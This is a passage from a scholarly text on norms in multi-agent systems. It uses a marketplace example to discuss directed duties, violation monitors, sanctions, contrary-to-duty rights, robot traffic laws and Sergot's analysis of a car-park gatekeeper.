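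Makinson's view suits a marketplace better than the view that only success infringes a's right, because c may try again and succeed. If only success counted, a could not demand that c stop until the bid was gone, and by then somebody else might have bought the cello. One could object to Makinson that a has lost nothing. On Markovich's account of directed duty, a would have a claim to compensation only if c's duty failed, and a duty not to delete the bid has not failed.

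The operator can adopt it without a new logic by forbidding the act that c did complete. Let *request* stand for "c asks the marketplace to delete a's bid". The duty is then

O_{c→a} ¬E_c *request*

Agent c breaches this duty as soon as it sends the message. In the coloured model, c's part in the step would be red whether the server accepted or rejected the request, as the rule about luck requires.

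This method covers only the acts the operator has listed, and agent c could try others, such as overloading the server or paying another agent to delete the bid. A general logical operator for attempts, like the one in Governatori and Rotolo's logic, would avoid the need for a list, but somebody would have to decide when a program is attempting something. If an attempt requires an intention, the system's operator needs access to c's internal state, which it lacks in an open system. If an attempt is any act that might have succeeded, the definition excludes c's request whenever the server is certain to reject it. The definition would also include a request from a harmless agent that mistyped an order number and could have deleted the wrong bid. A list of forbidden acts is incomplete, but the system's operator can apply it to the messages it receives.

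Norms about attempts can also protect agents that try to comply. In the storeroom model, an agent that tries to log in but finds the alarm occupied looks the same as one that never tried, because neither has logged in. If the norm instead required each agent to request a log-in whenever nobody was watching, b and d could both comply, even though the alarm would accept only one of them.

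## Detecting violations and responding to them

The marketplace operator can respond to a late delivery only if its software detects that the delivery is late. A program that does this is called a monitor. It compares the events that reach the marketplace with the norms in force, and reports breaches while the system is running.

### From a log of events to a report

Monitoring a deadline takes four steps:

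1. Record each event with its time and the order it concerns.
2. Work out which norms are in force after the event.
3. At each deadline, check whether the required event is in the record.
4. If it is missing, report the breach.

In the log below, if agent a pays by the end of day 3, agent b must deliver by the end of day 5. The table names the agents, but on the representative model the duties belong to their owners, Ada and Ben.

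| Time | Event | What the monitor derives |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00 | b offers the goods until noon. | a has the power to accept. |
| Day 1, 11:00 | a accepts. | a owes b 100 euros by the end of day 3. b must deliver by the end of day 5 if a pays on time. |
| Day 3, 16:00 | The bank confirms a's payment. | a owes nothing more. b owes a the goods by the end of day 5. |
| Day 4, 09:00 | b reports that it has sent the goods. | Nothing changes, because sending is not delivery. |
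| Day 5, 24:00 | The clock reaches the deadline. | The record contains no delivery, so b has missed the deadline. |
| Day 8, 14:00 | The courier confirms delivery. | The goods have arrived three days late. |

Neither agent sends a message at midnight on day 5. The breach is an omission, so the monitor needs a clock that produces an event at each deadline.

A useful violation report identifies the general norm as well as the particular failure. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2018) discusses a rule that a seller must supply an order within 48 hours of receiving acknowledgement of payment. With some earlier formalisms, a program can infer that the seller failed to supply a particular order by a particular hour, but not that the seller broke the 48-hour rule. Akinkunmi and Babalola therefore give each rule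 an identifier, so that a well-meaning seller can learn which rule to follow next time. The monitor can also use the identifier to check whether the rule was valid on the day, since nobody can violate a rule after the operator has repealed it.

A monitor can also count the wrong act as fulfilling an obligation. Suppose a bought the same goods from b last month. If the monitor checks only for a delivery before the deadline, it will accept last month's delivery for the current order. Akinkunmi and Babalola find this defect in a formalism that represents an obligation only by an act and a deadline. Recording the order number with every event avoids the problem.

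### Event rules and database queries

In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt develop executable specifications for open systems such as electronic markets. They use the event calculus, a logic in which a fact holds from the event that starts it until an event ends it. In the sale, a's payment starts b's duty to deliver, and the delivery ends it. From rules like these and the log, a program can compute that b has the duty at noon on day 4. Powers work the same way, so b's offer starts a's power to accept, and the arrival of noon ends it.

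Both the operator and the agents can use these computations. In *Initial Steps Towards Run-Time Support for Norm-Governed Systems*, Urovi, Bromuri and colleagues describe a service that computes, at each moment, which actions are physically possible, which are permitted, and what the sanctions are for breaking prohibitions. With such a service, agent a could check whether an eleventh purchase within the hour would break a rule before making it.

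Akinkunmi and Babalola object that the event calculus treats actions as instantaneous. If a robot has to sweep a street after snowfall, the rules can represent the start and end of the sweeping but not the sweeping itself. Delivery also takes time, so the operator has to choose one moment to count as the delivery, such as the courier's confirmation at the door.

Chopra and Singh (2016), in *Custard*, take the events from an existing database and define norms as queries over it. In a simplified version of their language, the norm for delivery reads:

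```
commitment Delivery seller to buyer
create    Agreed
detach    Paid [Agreed, Agreed + 2]
discharge Delivered [0, Agreed + 4]
```

The numbers are days. If the parties agree on day 1, the buyer must pay by day 3 and the seller must deliver by day 5. A compiler writes a database query for each stage of the commitment life cycle. On day 4 the query for violations returns nothing. On day 6 it returns the sale between a and b, because the database contains an on-time payment but no on-time delivery. Chopra and Singh report that even for simple norms the generated queries are about ten times as long as the specification, and that writing them by hand is tedious and error-prone.

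Every norm in Custard specifies who is accountable and who may demand an account. The query therefore returns a as the creditor and b as the debtor, so the operator knows where to send a refund. Norms can also refer to other norms. In Chopra and Singh's main example, a company that stores patients' health records commits to declaring a third party "out of compliance" if the third party forwards data more than twice in a year despite a prohibition. A marketplace could do the same with sellers who repeatedly deliver late.

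Chopra and Singh treat an authorisation as a claim that the authorising party provide access, and they assume that nobody can violate it because software guarantees the access. In the sale, this assumption fails for a's right to inspect the goods because Ben's agent controls the storeroom camera. The operator should therefore write that right as a commitment by b.

Chopra and Singh prove that once a norm instance is violated, it stays violated, so the delivery on day 8 does not erase the missed deadline. In practice, this holds only if the record is complete. If the courier delivers on day 5 but uploads the confirmation on day 6, a query run in between will report a violation that never happened. The operator can wait a day before acting on the result.

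The same approach works with records that no single operator controls. In *Hercule*, Christie, Chopra and Singh (2021) compute the states of norms from events on a blockchain. They prefer this to smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out an agreement automatically, because smart contracts are inflexible and interfere with the parties' autonomy.

### Repeated breaches

Anderson's constant S is either true or false, so it cannot show that b has broken the same norm twice. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, replace it with operators that carry labels:

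Viol_{i,b,t₁,t₂}(F)

For an act, this means that b has violated norm i at time t₂ by seeing to F, which has counted as a violation since t₁. A separate version covers omissions, where the violation is failing to see to F by a deadline. Because each violation has its own time, a second breach of the norm is a new violation.

Mellema and Dignum detect omissions by comparing the number of deadlines that have passed with the number of times the agent has done what was required plus the number of earlier violations. Suppose that b must bring Ada a loaf of bread by each of three Fridays, and it brings one on the first Friday but none on the second. By then there have been two deadlines, one delivery and no earlier violation, so b is in violation. If b brings a loaf on the third Friday, there are three deadlines, two deliveries and one violation. The numbers match, so the monitor does not report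 the second Friday again. If b brings nothing on the third Friday, it commits a second violation.

The count also credits b for delivering early. If b had brought two loaves on the first Friday, it would not have been in violation on the second. This makes sense for rent, which a tenant can pay in advance, but not for bread, because Ada's second loaf would be stale by the second Friday.

A more serious limit for a marketplace is that the logic cannot represent two obligations under the same norm with different deadlines at once. In Mellema and Dignum's example, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or missed its deadline. A seller with a hundred open orders has a hundred deadlines under one delivery rule. The labels also omit the counterparty. The operator could fix both problems by giving each order its own norm label and storing the buyer's name with it,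 which is close to what Custard does.

Mellema and Dignum define further operators for violations that an agent has repaired and violations for which it has been punished. These let them write contrary-to-duty norms, which apply because another norm has been broken. In their example, a visitor who drops litter in a plaza has to pick it up before leaving, and has to pay a fine only if they don't. They also add norms that require anyone who sees the littering to call out the offender, and somebody else to call out an onlooker who stays silent.

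In the same example, throwing a can implies littering, so an agent that throws one commits two violations, one for throwing and one for littering. An operator who charged a fee per violation would have to avoid charging an agent twice for one act.

### What a monitor with partial sight can establish

The operator of m sees messages and payments, but it has no camera at Ada's door. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse monitors that observe only part of what happens. They call one possible course of events a run, and a norm is the set of runs that comply with it. When a run takes place, the monitor produces the set of all runs that are compatible with its observations. There are three possible results:

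- If every run in the set violates the norm, the monitor detects a violation.
- If every run in the set complies, the monitor detects compliance.
- If some violate and some comply, the monitor establishes neither.

Suppose the operator receives a notice when the courier collects the goods, but none when they arrive. Consider three runs under the norm that the goods must arrive by day 5.

| Courier collects | Goods arrive | The run | The monitor detects |
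|---|---|---|---|
| day 4 | day 5 | complies | neither |
| day 4 | day 8 | violates | neither |
| day 7 | day 8 | violates | a violation |

This monitor is sound, which means that every violation it detects is real. It isn't complete, because it misses a violation when the courier collects on day 4 and delivers on day 8. A monitor of this kind is sound whenever the set always includes the run that actually took place, because if every run in the set violates the norm, the actual run does too. By the same argument, such a monitor never certifies a breach as compliance.

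A faulty monitor, such as one with a noisy camera, may rule out the run that actually happened and can then raise a false alarm. Relying on agent a's report that nothing has arrived could also lead to a false alarm, because a might lie to get a refund.

Two weak monitors can be sufficient together. Suppose a norm requires that after day 5 a paying buyer has either the goods or a refund, but not both. The courier's records show whether the goods arrived, and the bank's records show whether b returned the money. Neither record alone shows whether the norm was violated. If the goods have arrived, for example, the buyer may or may not also have a refund. Each record is consistent with a set of possible runs, and only one run is in both sets, so the operator can classify every case. In a parallel example, Bulling and colleagues show that a single monitor that reports only whether both facts are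 true is not enough, because it cannot distinguish a buyer who has one of the two from a buyer who has neither.

Where better records would cost too much or don't exist, the operator can monitor a different norm. *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors*, by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, shows how to approximate the original norm with one that the available monitor can check perfectly and that misses as few violations as possible. For the collection notices, the approximation might be "hand the goods to the courier by day 4". This would detect a seller who hands them over on day 7, but not a courier who takes four days. The operator should use the approximation only to decide when to fine b, because a still has a claim to receive the goods by day 5.

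### Rules for language-model agents

A monitor can also run on the owner's side and check an agent's actions before they take effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for rules that constrain agents built on large language models. Each rule consists of an event that triggers it, conditions to test, and a response. Ada could write a rule for her agent as follows:

- **Event:** a is about to make a payment.
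- **Condition:** the amount exceeds 100 euros.
- **Response:** a must ask Ada to confirm.

Another possible response is for the agent to examine its own conduct afterwards. The developers implemented AgentSpec for agents that write and run code, embodied agents, and autonomous vehicles, and evaluated it on three datasets. An evaluation in these domains can test whether rules stop unsafe actions, but not whether a trading partner receives what the agent owes.

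These rules restrict one agent and do not represent a counterparty. Even if a condition named Ben, the rule would not give him a claim or let him waive anything. If Ada is asleep on day 3, her rule works as intended and holds back a payment of 130 euros that she has already agreed to make, so she breaches her duty to Ben. A rule triggered by an action also does not cover omissions. To make her agent pay on time, Ada would need a rule triggered by a clock, as the marketplace does.

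### Deterring a breach and making it good

Once a monitor has detected a breach, a sanction can serve to deter violations or to remove the harm (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013, *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*). A fine for tax evasion is meant to deter, so it should be heavy enough to cancel what the evader gained. A library fine can instead compensate for the late return, and if nobody else wants the book, the library may prefer the money.

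Deterrence and compensation call for different amounts. Suppose b saves 20 euros by using a slow courier. If the monitor detects every late delivery, a fine slightly above 20 euros removes the gain. If it detects only half, the fine has to exceed 40 euros. Compensation depends on Ada's loss from the delay, regardless of the chance of detection, and goes to her rather than to the marketplace.

The same breach can also deserve different responses. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, write sanctions as rules separate from the norms. In their example, an agent that misses a three-second deadline is fined unless it is in an emergency. A marketplace could use such an exception to spare a seller whose storeroom has flooded. Applying the fine can also become another agent's duty, with its own deadline, and the system removes that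 agent if it fails.

### Who decides what follows a late delivery?

In these examples the consequences depend on rules, the operator or an enforcing agent, but the buyer may want a say. Dong, van der Torre and Yu (2025), in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, therefore describe what follows a breach in terms of rights. They illustrate the four kinds with a lease:

- **Claim:** if the tenant pays late, the landlord automatically has a claim to a late fee.
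- **Liberty:** if the landlord fails to provide heating, the tenant may withhold rent.
- **Power:** if the tenant pays late, the landlord can create a claim to the fee by recognising the violation.
- **Immunity:** if the rent is late for an accepted reason, such as a payroll failure beyond the tenant's control, the landlord cannot create a claim to the fee.

An added power of revision lets the parties move the rent date. When they do, the landlord loses the power to recognise a breach of the old date.

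In their notation, Claim_{b←a}(*comp*/*late*) means that a has a claim against b for compensation on the condition that the delivery is late. ⟨V_a⟩ stands for a's act of recognising a violation, and ⟨R_{ab}⟩ for a revision by a and b together. The three responses to a late delivery are:

- Automatic claim: Claim_{b←a}(*comp*/*late*)
- Claim after recognition: ⟨V_a⟩ Claim_{b←a}(*comp*/*late*)
- Joint revision: ⟨R_{ab}⟩ ¬Claim_{b←a}(*comp*/*late*)

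The agreement must specify in advance whether the claim arises automatically or only after recognition. Suppose compensation for lateness is 10 euros and the goods arrive on day 8, as in the log.

| | Automatic claim | Claim after recognition | Joint revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 5 | b owes a 10 euros. | b owes no compensation yet. a can recognise the breach, wait, or agree a revision with b. | b owes no compensation yet. a has the same choices. |
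| Day 6 | a and b can no longer revise the missed deadline. | a recognises the breach, so b owes 10 euros. a and b can no longer revise the deadline. | a and b move the deadline to day 8. a can no longer recognise a breach of the old one. |
| Day 8 | The goods arrive, but b still owes 10 euros. | The goods arrive, but b still owes 10 euros. | The goods arrive on time under the new deadline, and b owes nothing. |

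If b also misses the revised deadline, a new case opens, and a can choose again.

Dong and colleagues let the agreement determine whether a remedy replaces the original duty or adds to it. The 10 euros should add to the duty, because Ada still wants the goods. A full refund should replace it, because otherwise she would get both the goods and her money back.

They also distinguish an exception from permission to be late. If a flood counts as an exception, party a cannot recognise a violation at all, although the parties may still revise or end the agreement. If a has only given party b an extra day, a can recognise a violation once that day is over.

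#### Gaps in the specification

A program following this specification would take in recorded facts and acts and report which claims, powers and immunities exist and why. Dong and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They do not evaluate it, and they leave the semantics, which would define exactly when each formula is true, to later work.

The need for a semantics shows in their rule that recognition and revision exclude each other. They write it as ⟨V_a⟩[R_{ab}]⊥ and ⟨R_{ab}⟩[V_a]⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. In ordinary dynamic logic, ⟨V_a⟩ implies that a can recognise a violation, while [R_{ab}]⊥ means that no revision is possible. If both formulas hold in every situation, they conflict:

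1. By the first formula, a can recognise a violation and reach a situation in which no revision is possible.
2. By the second formula, a revision is possible in every situation, including that one.

The formulas [V_a][R_{ab}]⊥ and [R_{ab}][V_a]⊥ would instead express the intended meaning, that after either act the other is impossible. Each act would also need a case number, because a breach that agent a recognised last month should not prevent a revision this month.

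The listed transitions also do not cover late performance. Suppose a is still waiting when the goods arrive on day 8. It may recognise, revise or go on waiting, and nothing limits how long it may wait. Agent a could accept the goods and, a year later, demand 10 euros. The operator can add a rule that the power to recognise ends a fixed time after delivery.

With an automatic claim, the agents cannot revise a deadline once it has been missed, even if both want to, though they can still settle the compensation. This restriction would protect a's compensation if b could revise the deadline alone. But a joint revision already needs a's consent, so the restriction only prevents a from making a bargain it prefers.

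#### How an agent could choose

The specification lets the parties' agents choose among recognising, waiting and revising. Dong and colleagues propose that an agent compare its options in pairs by weighing the reasons for each. A reason has a justifying weight, which helps to make an option permissible, and a requiring weight, which helps to rule out its rivals. An option is permissible against a rival if its justifying weight is at least as great as the rival's requiring weight.

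In one example, a city pays a contractor late for renovating a park. A 30-day extension is permissible because its justifying weight of 5 exceeds the requiring weight of 3 for recognising the violation. Recognising the violation has a justifying weight of 3, which is less than the extension's requiring weight of 4, so it is not permissible. A 14-day extension and a 30-day extension are each permissible when weighed against the other, and the shorter one is preferred because it is fairer to the contractor.

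The weights in this example are stipulated. The method also requires an option to be permissible against every alternative, but the example compares the 14-day extension only with the 30-day one, not with recognition or waiting. Even a complete comparison would not be enough, because the other party must also accept the revision.

#### Revision by the operator

The operator of a system can also revise its norms. Dell'Anna and colleagues consider an operator that replaces norms while the system is running because those norms defeat the system's objectives. In their example, a 10 km road has a speed limit of 15 km/h, and the operator wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes. The operator can raise the limit, apply it only in heavy traffic, or cut the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 euros so that more drivers exceed the limit.

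A similar change to delivery times would relax the norm for every seller, whereas a joint revision affects only the parties who agree to it. The change may make sense for future sales if the monitor shows that most sellers miss a five-day deadline. The buyers' immunities determine whether it also applies to existing sales.

### Is an unrecognised breach a violation?

Dong and colleagues hold that, when recognition is required, there is no recognised violation and no duty to compensate until the creditor acts. They also describe recognition as turning non-fulfilment into a violation, which suggests that a missed deadline is not a violation until the creditor recognises it.

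The best argument for this view is that the claim belongs to a. Ada may be away until day 9 and not care when the goods arrive. If the marketplace recorded a violation anyway, b's reputation would suffer for a delay that its only creditor did not mind. It may also be unclear on day 6 whether the delay is excused, and calling b a violator would be premature until someone decides whether the flood counts as an exception. On this view, a revision on day 6 erases no violation, because the agents change the deadline before anyone has established one.

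On the opposing view, missing the deadline is already a breach, whatever a does later. Otherwise the norm could not guide b on day 4, when b has to decide whether to pack the goods. Also, if a's declaration alone created the violation, a could declare one after a punctual delivery, which the condition *late* in the formula is there to prevent. And a's silence does not show that a is content, since its server may have failed, its mandate may not cover complaints, or Ada may fear losing her only supplier. Bulling and colleagues' definitions support this view, because under them a run violates a norm whether or not anyone detects it.

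The second view fits directed duties better. Agent b owed the goods by day 5, no exception applied, and the goods did not come. Markovich's young child likewise has a claim despite being unable to enforce it. The first view is right about the remedy, which can reasonably wait for the creditor. Custard can express this division by making compensation depend on both the breach and its recognition:

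```
commitment Compensation seller to buyer
create    violated Delivery
detach    Recognised except Revised
discharge Compensated [0, Recognised + 3]
```

Removing the line that begins with "detach", and counting the three days from the breach, would make the claim automatic.

A revision on day 6 is then difficult to handle, because Chopra and Singh treat a violation as permanent, while Dong and colleagues no longer count the old non-fulfilment as a violation. The marketplace can keep a private record that b missed the original deadline but exclude it from sanctions and from b's public rating. The operator should still check the private record occasionally, because a seller with forty late deliveries and no recognised violations may have patient customers or customers who are afraid to complain.

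## Do these specifications describe the constraints agents face?

Ada and Ben's marketplace suits a formal specification unusually well because one operator writes the rules, sees the messages and decides complaints, and every agent has an account there. Elsewhere, agents face rules written without software in mind and deal with parties with whom they have no agreement.

### Between free choice and fixed laws

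In *Rights for Multi-agent Systems* (2002), Eduardo Alonso argued that rights suit open settings better than the two usual ways to coordinate agents. One is to let each agent maximise its own utility, a number that measures how well an outcome serves its goals. Alonso held that utility calculations cannot account for an important part of what agents do. The other is for a designer to impose "social laws" on all agents before the system starts, which he held restricts agents too much when nobody can fully specify their activity in advance. He proposed rights as a halfway concept because they prohibit specific actions and leave agents otherwise free. He continued this work in *Rights and Argumentation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2004).

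Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow, in *Right-based Coordination for Environments with Changing Complexity*, list what follows when an agent has a right to perform a set of actions:

- The agent may perform any of them, subject to certain constraints.
- The rest of the group may not do anything that inhibits it.
- The group must prevent such interference and may eventually punish the offender.

The first two items resemble Sergot's vested right. The third adds a duty to protect. If a has a right to keep its bid for the old cello in the order book and c tries to delete it, the other agents must help a. But a duty on "the group" does not specify which agents have to act. If fifty agents each wait for another to act, c deletes the bid and the operator cannot tell which of them failed. The operator would have to name the agents that must act and those that are responsible for a failure, as Aldewereld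 and colleagues do for group norms.

### Traffic laws for robots

Alonso's case depends partly on how restrictive social laws are. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, designed such laws for mobile robots with different programmers. They rejected having a single programmer control every robot. They also doubted that robots could settle every conflict as it arose, because a central arbiter might receive too many requests or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. A simple law can remove most of these conflicts. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and each programmer can rely on this when planning a route.

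Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out two sets of traffic laws for robots on a square grid. At each step a robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they are on the same square.

Under the first law, all robots move constantly along one winding route that visits every square and returns to its start. They cannot collide, because they all advance one square at a time, and they need no sensors. But they cannot choose their route, so on a 10 by 10 grid a robot needs 99 moves to reach the square just behind it.

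The second law is for robots that can detect others on neighbouring squares. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original grid. Where two streets cross, the robot that reached the crossing first goes first. If two robots arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. Shoham and Tennenholtz report that robots can then plan near-optimal routes and still avoid collisions.

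Alonso's objection therefore applies to the first law much more than to the second. Shoham and Tennenholtz were looking for a balance between freedom and cooperation, which is also what Alonso wants from rights. The two approaches differ when something unexpected happens after the system has started. If the robot with priority breaks down just before the crossing, a robot that arrived later must keep waiting, because the priority rule has no exception for breakdowns. A designer could add one, but only after thinking of that case. If priority were a claim, the owner of the broken robot could waive it.

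Social laws also work only if agents obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged this assumption, and that some laws may be irrational for agents with different designers to obey. Rights alone do not solve this problem, since an agent that ignores a law can also ignore a right. Alonso's third item addresses this with protection and punishment, but then the other agents need a reason to provide them.

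### Norms with a memory

A designer can also make norms less rigid without introducing rights. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, let norms change with circumstances. In their simplest case, one producer makes one item at a time and two consumers keep asking for it. A fixed norm offers three options for the moments when both ask at once:

- Forbid the producer to serve the first consumer, who may then never receive anything.
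- Forbid the producer to serve the second consumer, with the same result for that consumer.
- Forbid neither, in which case the producer may still choose the same consumer every time.

None of these guarantees that both consumers eventually get what they asked for. A norm that requires the producer to serve them in turn does, but applying it requires keeping track of whose turn it is.

This flexibility makes norms harder to compute. Deciding whether a suitable set of fixed norms exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. With changing norms the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is certain to grow exponentially with the size of the system. An operator can still write by hand a rule about taking turns. An agent that joins later may see who gets served without knowing why, so Huang and colleagues also study whether a new agent can work out the current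 norms from experience.

A rule about turns would be enough for the two consumers, so Alonso's premise that fixed laws fail in changing conditions does not directly show that agents need rights. Rights become useful if the consumers want to depart from the rule. For example, if a has a claim to the next item and c needs it urgently, a can let c go first, perhaps for a payment.

### Three kinds of driver

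In 2013 Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow tested the argument in a traffic simulator. Cars approached a junction with traffic lights from four directions. There were three kinds of driver:

- **Self-interested drivers** looked for the best way to their exit. Their utility rose with speed and fell if they crashed.
- **Norm-following drivers** went only on green, kept to the correct lane for their exit, and stopped if another car got in front of them in the junction.
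- **Right-based drivers** had a right to enter on green, to enter whenever the junction was empty, to drive wherever they wanted, and not to be obstructed inside the junction.

The experiment used roads with one or two lanes in each direction and four settings for how often new cars arrived. With one lane, neither the norm-following nor the right-based drivers crashed, while the self-interested drivers had between 30 and 666 crashes. The table gives the results for two lanes.

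| Arrival setting | Self-interested | Norm-following | Right-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,346 left the junction, 217 crashed | 1,585 left, 12 crashed | 1,592 left, 4 crashed |
| 2 | 2,185 left, 429 crashed | 2,622 left, 40 crashed | 2,634 left, 25 crashed |
| 3 | 5,053 left, 2,495 crashed | 6,371 left, 32 crashed | 6,525 left, 37 crashed |
| 4 | 4,064 left, 8,336 crashed | 6,371 left, 32 crashed | 6,508 left, 45 crashed |

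In the fourth setting, about two thirds of the self-interested drivers who entered the junction crashed. The other two groups, the right-based drivers and the norm-followers, did about equally well. Right-based drivers got roughly 2% more cars through than norm-followers in the third and fourth settings but crashed slightly more often. They crashed less often in the first two settings, but in the second their average speed was 15, compared with 23 for the norm-followers. Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow conclude that agents with rights cope with complex situations as well as "enslaved" agents do, while keeping their autonomy.

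The paper calls its results "very preliminary", and there are reasons for even more caution. It describes the four settings as one new car every 50, 100, 300 and 500 time steps, which should reduce traffic from each setting to the next, yet the number of cars rises. At those rates, thousands of cars also could not enter in runs of 100 time steps. In the fourth setting with two lanes, the paper reports 6,045 norm-following cars entering and 6,371 leaving, probably because of a misprint. It gives a single figure for each result and no measure of variation, so the difference between 12 crashes and 4 may be due to chance.

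More basically, the experiment may not have tested rights at all. Unlike the norm-followers, the right-based drivers could cross an empty junction on red, but adding the norm "you may enter on red if the junction is empty" would give the norm-followers the same freedom. The right not to be obstructed is a real claim, but no driver in the reported design waives it, complains about a breach or punishes an offender. The results support having some rules at a busy junction, but do not show that those rules need to take the form of rights.

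### The gatekeeper

Everyday rules can be hard to express even when everybody understands them. Sergot adapts an example by Ronald Lee about a university car park. The university has banned an administrator, x, from parking there, and a gatekeeper, g, controls the entrance. The rules might allow the gatekeeper to stop x's car from entering but not to remove it once it is inside.

Sergot points out that a gatekeeper is fairly similar to a program that controls which entries others may store in a file. The marketplace could have the same rule for a moderator agent. The agent may reject new listings from a suspended seller but may not delete existing ones, because buyers might already have ordered the goods.

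Let *parked* mean that x's car is in the car park. In a language without time, keeping the car out and removing it are both E_g ¬*parked*. The university then has two formulas to choose from, and neither is right:

- P E_g ¬*parked* lets the gatekeeper see to it that the car is not there, but does not rule out removing it.
- ¬P E_g ¬*parked* rules out removing the car, but also forbids the gatekeeper to keep it out.

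The rule needs the state of the car park both before and after the gatekeeper acts, so Sergot writes it with the 0 and 1 from the fence example:

P E_g(0:¬*parked* ∧ 1:¬*parked*)

¬P E_g(0:*parked* ∧ 1:¬*parked*)

The first formula permits the gatekeeper to see to it that a car outside stays outside, and the second forbids the gatekeeper to see to it that a car inside ends up outside.

Sergot suggests that one might strengthen the permission to a duty:

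O(0:¬*parked* → E_g 1:¬*parked*)

Whenever the car is outside at the start of a step, the gatekeeper must see to it that the car is still outside at the end. A gatekeeper who leaves the gate open breaches this duty even if x happens to stay at home, because nothing the gatekeeper did kept the car out. That seems fair, but the gatekeeper is also in breach, whatever they do, when the car is in another city and could not arrive within the step. This is because, on the definition of E that Sergot uses for steps of this kind, nobody can see to something inevitable. The duty should apply only when the car could otherwise get in.

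Two moments are not always enough to describe a constraint. In an example of Sergot's, Alice may park if and only if it is raining. Parking takes time, so one could check the weather when she starts, when she finishes or throughout. Sergot finds checking at the start most natural, but says that this would require far-reaching changes to the logic of action. The same problem arises if Ada's agent may buy only while the price is below 100 euros. The price might rise after the agent sends its acceptance but before the message reaches the server, so the operator has to decide which moment counts.

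### Can anyone use 65,535 positions?

The gatekeeper's job is to control what someone else does. In symbols, E_g ¬E_x *parked* means that g sees to it that x does not see to it that the car is parked. Sergot finds 16 possible combinations of conduct when one agent may control another in this way, which gives 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 positions. STIT logics exclude four of the combinations, which reduces the number of positions to 4,095.

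Many of the distinctions are very fine. In one combination, g sees to it that x keeps the car out. In another, x keeps the car out without g bringing this about, and g sees to it that x does not park it. A university could permit one and forbid the other, though it is hard to imagine why it would. Sergot doubts that analysis at this level has any real value and fears that its precision may be "simply unusable in practice".

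One reply is that nobody has to read the whole list. Sergot has built a program that asks questions and uses each answer to narrow down the remaining positions. Finding one position among the 65,535 is less work than it sounds, since 16 yes-or-no answers, one for each combination, are always enough.

Larger problems also become manageable if the program starts with broad questions. Sergot considers x and a second administrator who has two cars. Two people and three cars give 512 combinations of conduct, but the university rules out half of them by stating that x's car may not be there. About a dozen questions settle the smaller parts of the problem and about a dozen more settle the whole, depending on the answers.

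Some of these questions are clearly worth asking. The rules as Sergot first states them allow the second administrator to park either car but leave open whether both may be there at once. Somebody who runs a marketplace might similarly find that its rules let a seller use either of two accounts without settling whether both may be active at the same time. If the answer does not matter, the program can leave the point undecided.

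The reply works less well for questions that people misunderstand. Suppose the program asks whether x may see to it that the other administrator's car is parked. Most people would say no, because they imagine x taking the keys. But if the car won't start and the two of them push it in together, then in some logics of action both have seen to it that the car is parked, so answering "no" would forbid x from helping.

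Sergot finds the same mistake in Lindahl's own book. Lindahl describes a man, John, who may neither bring it about that his neighbour's house is painted white nor prevent it. But there are probably permitted cases in which John and his neighbour both bring it about, for instance by painting the house together. If Lindahl could misread such a formula, the operator of a marketplace is likely to as well. The program should at least illustrate each answer with a short example of what that answer would forbid.

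Using a language model to translate the rules into formulas would not remove the need for these questions. For example, the rule "The assistant agent may add goods to the list" fits three of Kanger's six positions. A model that chooses one of them might match an expert's formula, and so score well on accuracy, without identifying the ambiguity. The most useful output would be a question to the operator about which position is meant.

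Sergot concludes that it is pointless to look for a fixed set of basic types to which all such relations reduce, because one can always add more detail. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop. In a marketplace, it is sensible to stop when the remaining positions would all lead to the same decision on any complaint the operator expects to receive.

### Vague terms

More questions would not help with a term that has no sharp meaning. Suppose b promises to deliver the old cello "in good condition", and it arrives with a thin scratch on the back. With *good* for "the cello arrives in good condition", b's duty is

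O_{b→a} E_b *good*

From this formula the operator cannot tell whether a scratch is enough for a breach.

The parties could replace the term with a precise test, such as no cracks and no scratch longer than two centimetres. Both agents could then check the cello against the test before it leaves the storeroom. But a cello with thirty shorter scratches would pass, even though no buyer would say it was in good condition.

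They could instead give an arbitrator, j, the power to decide. If *ruled* means that j rules within three days of delivery that the cello was not in good condition, the marketplace can adopt this rule:

E_j *ruled* ⇒_m ¬*good*

The specification still contains a vague term, but it now specifies who settles its meaning. This gives b less guidance when it packs the cello, because it has to guess how j would rule. A mistaken ruling also has the same effect as a correct one, so the parties may want a power to appeal. A third approach is to let the compensation rise with the damage, which makes the exact border between good and bad condition less important.

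Rights have an advantage over a plain list of rules here, because they include powers and can therefore assign the decision to somebody.

### Exceptions that nobody foresaw

Suppose x's car enters the car park while the gatekeeper is at lunch, and later catches fire. The gatekeeper could push it away from the other cars, but the rule forbids removing it. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking about parking disputes. A defeasible rule could make an exception for fires, but only if its author had thought of them.

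The rule becomes more flexible if the gatekeeper owes the duty to x:

O_{g→x} ¬E_g(0:*parked* ∧ 1:¬*parked*)

The gatekeeper can now call x, who will presumably be glad to have the car moved. Nobody needed to foresee the fire, because x can waive the duty for any reason. This is the best support for Alonso's view that rights suit activities that nobody can fully specify in advance.

The gatekeeper can get x's consent to move the car only if x answers the telephone. If x has left a software agent in charge, the agent may not be authorised to give that consent. Even x's consent is not enough if the gatekeeper owes the same duty to the university, for example because the university's insurance does not cover staff who move cars. The university could give the gatekeeper a liberty to act in emergencies and a duty to justify the decision afterwards. "Emergency" is also a vague term, but someone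 can judge after the fire whether it applied.

Consent is also useless if the university has regimented the rule, for example with a barrier that lets no car leave without x's card, because the gatekeeper then has permission but can't act on it.

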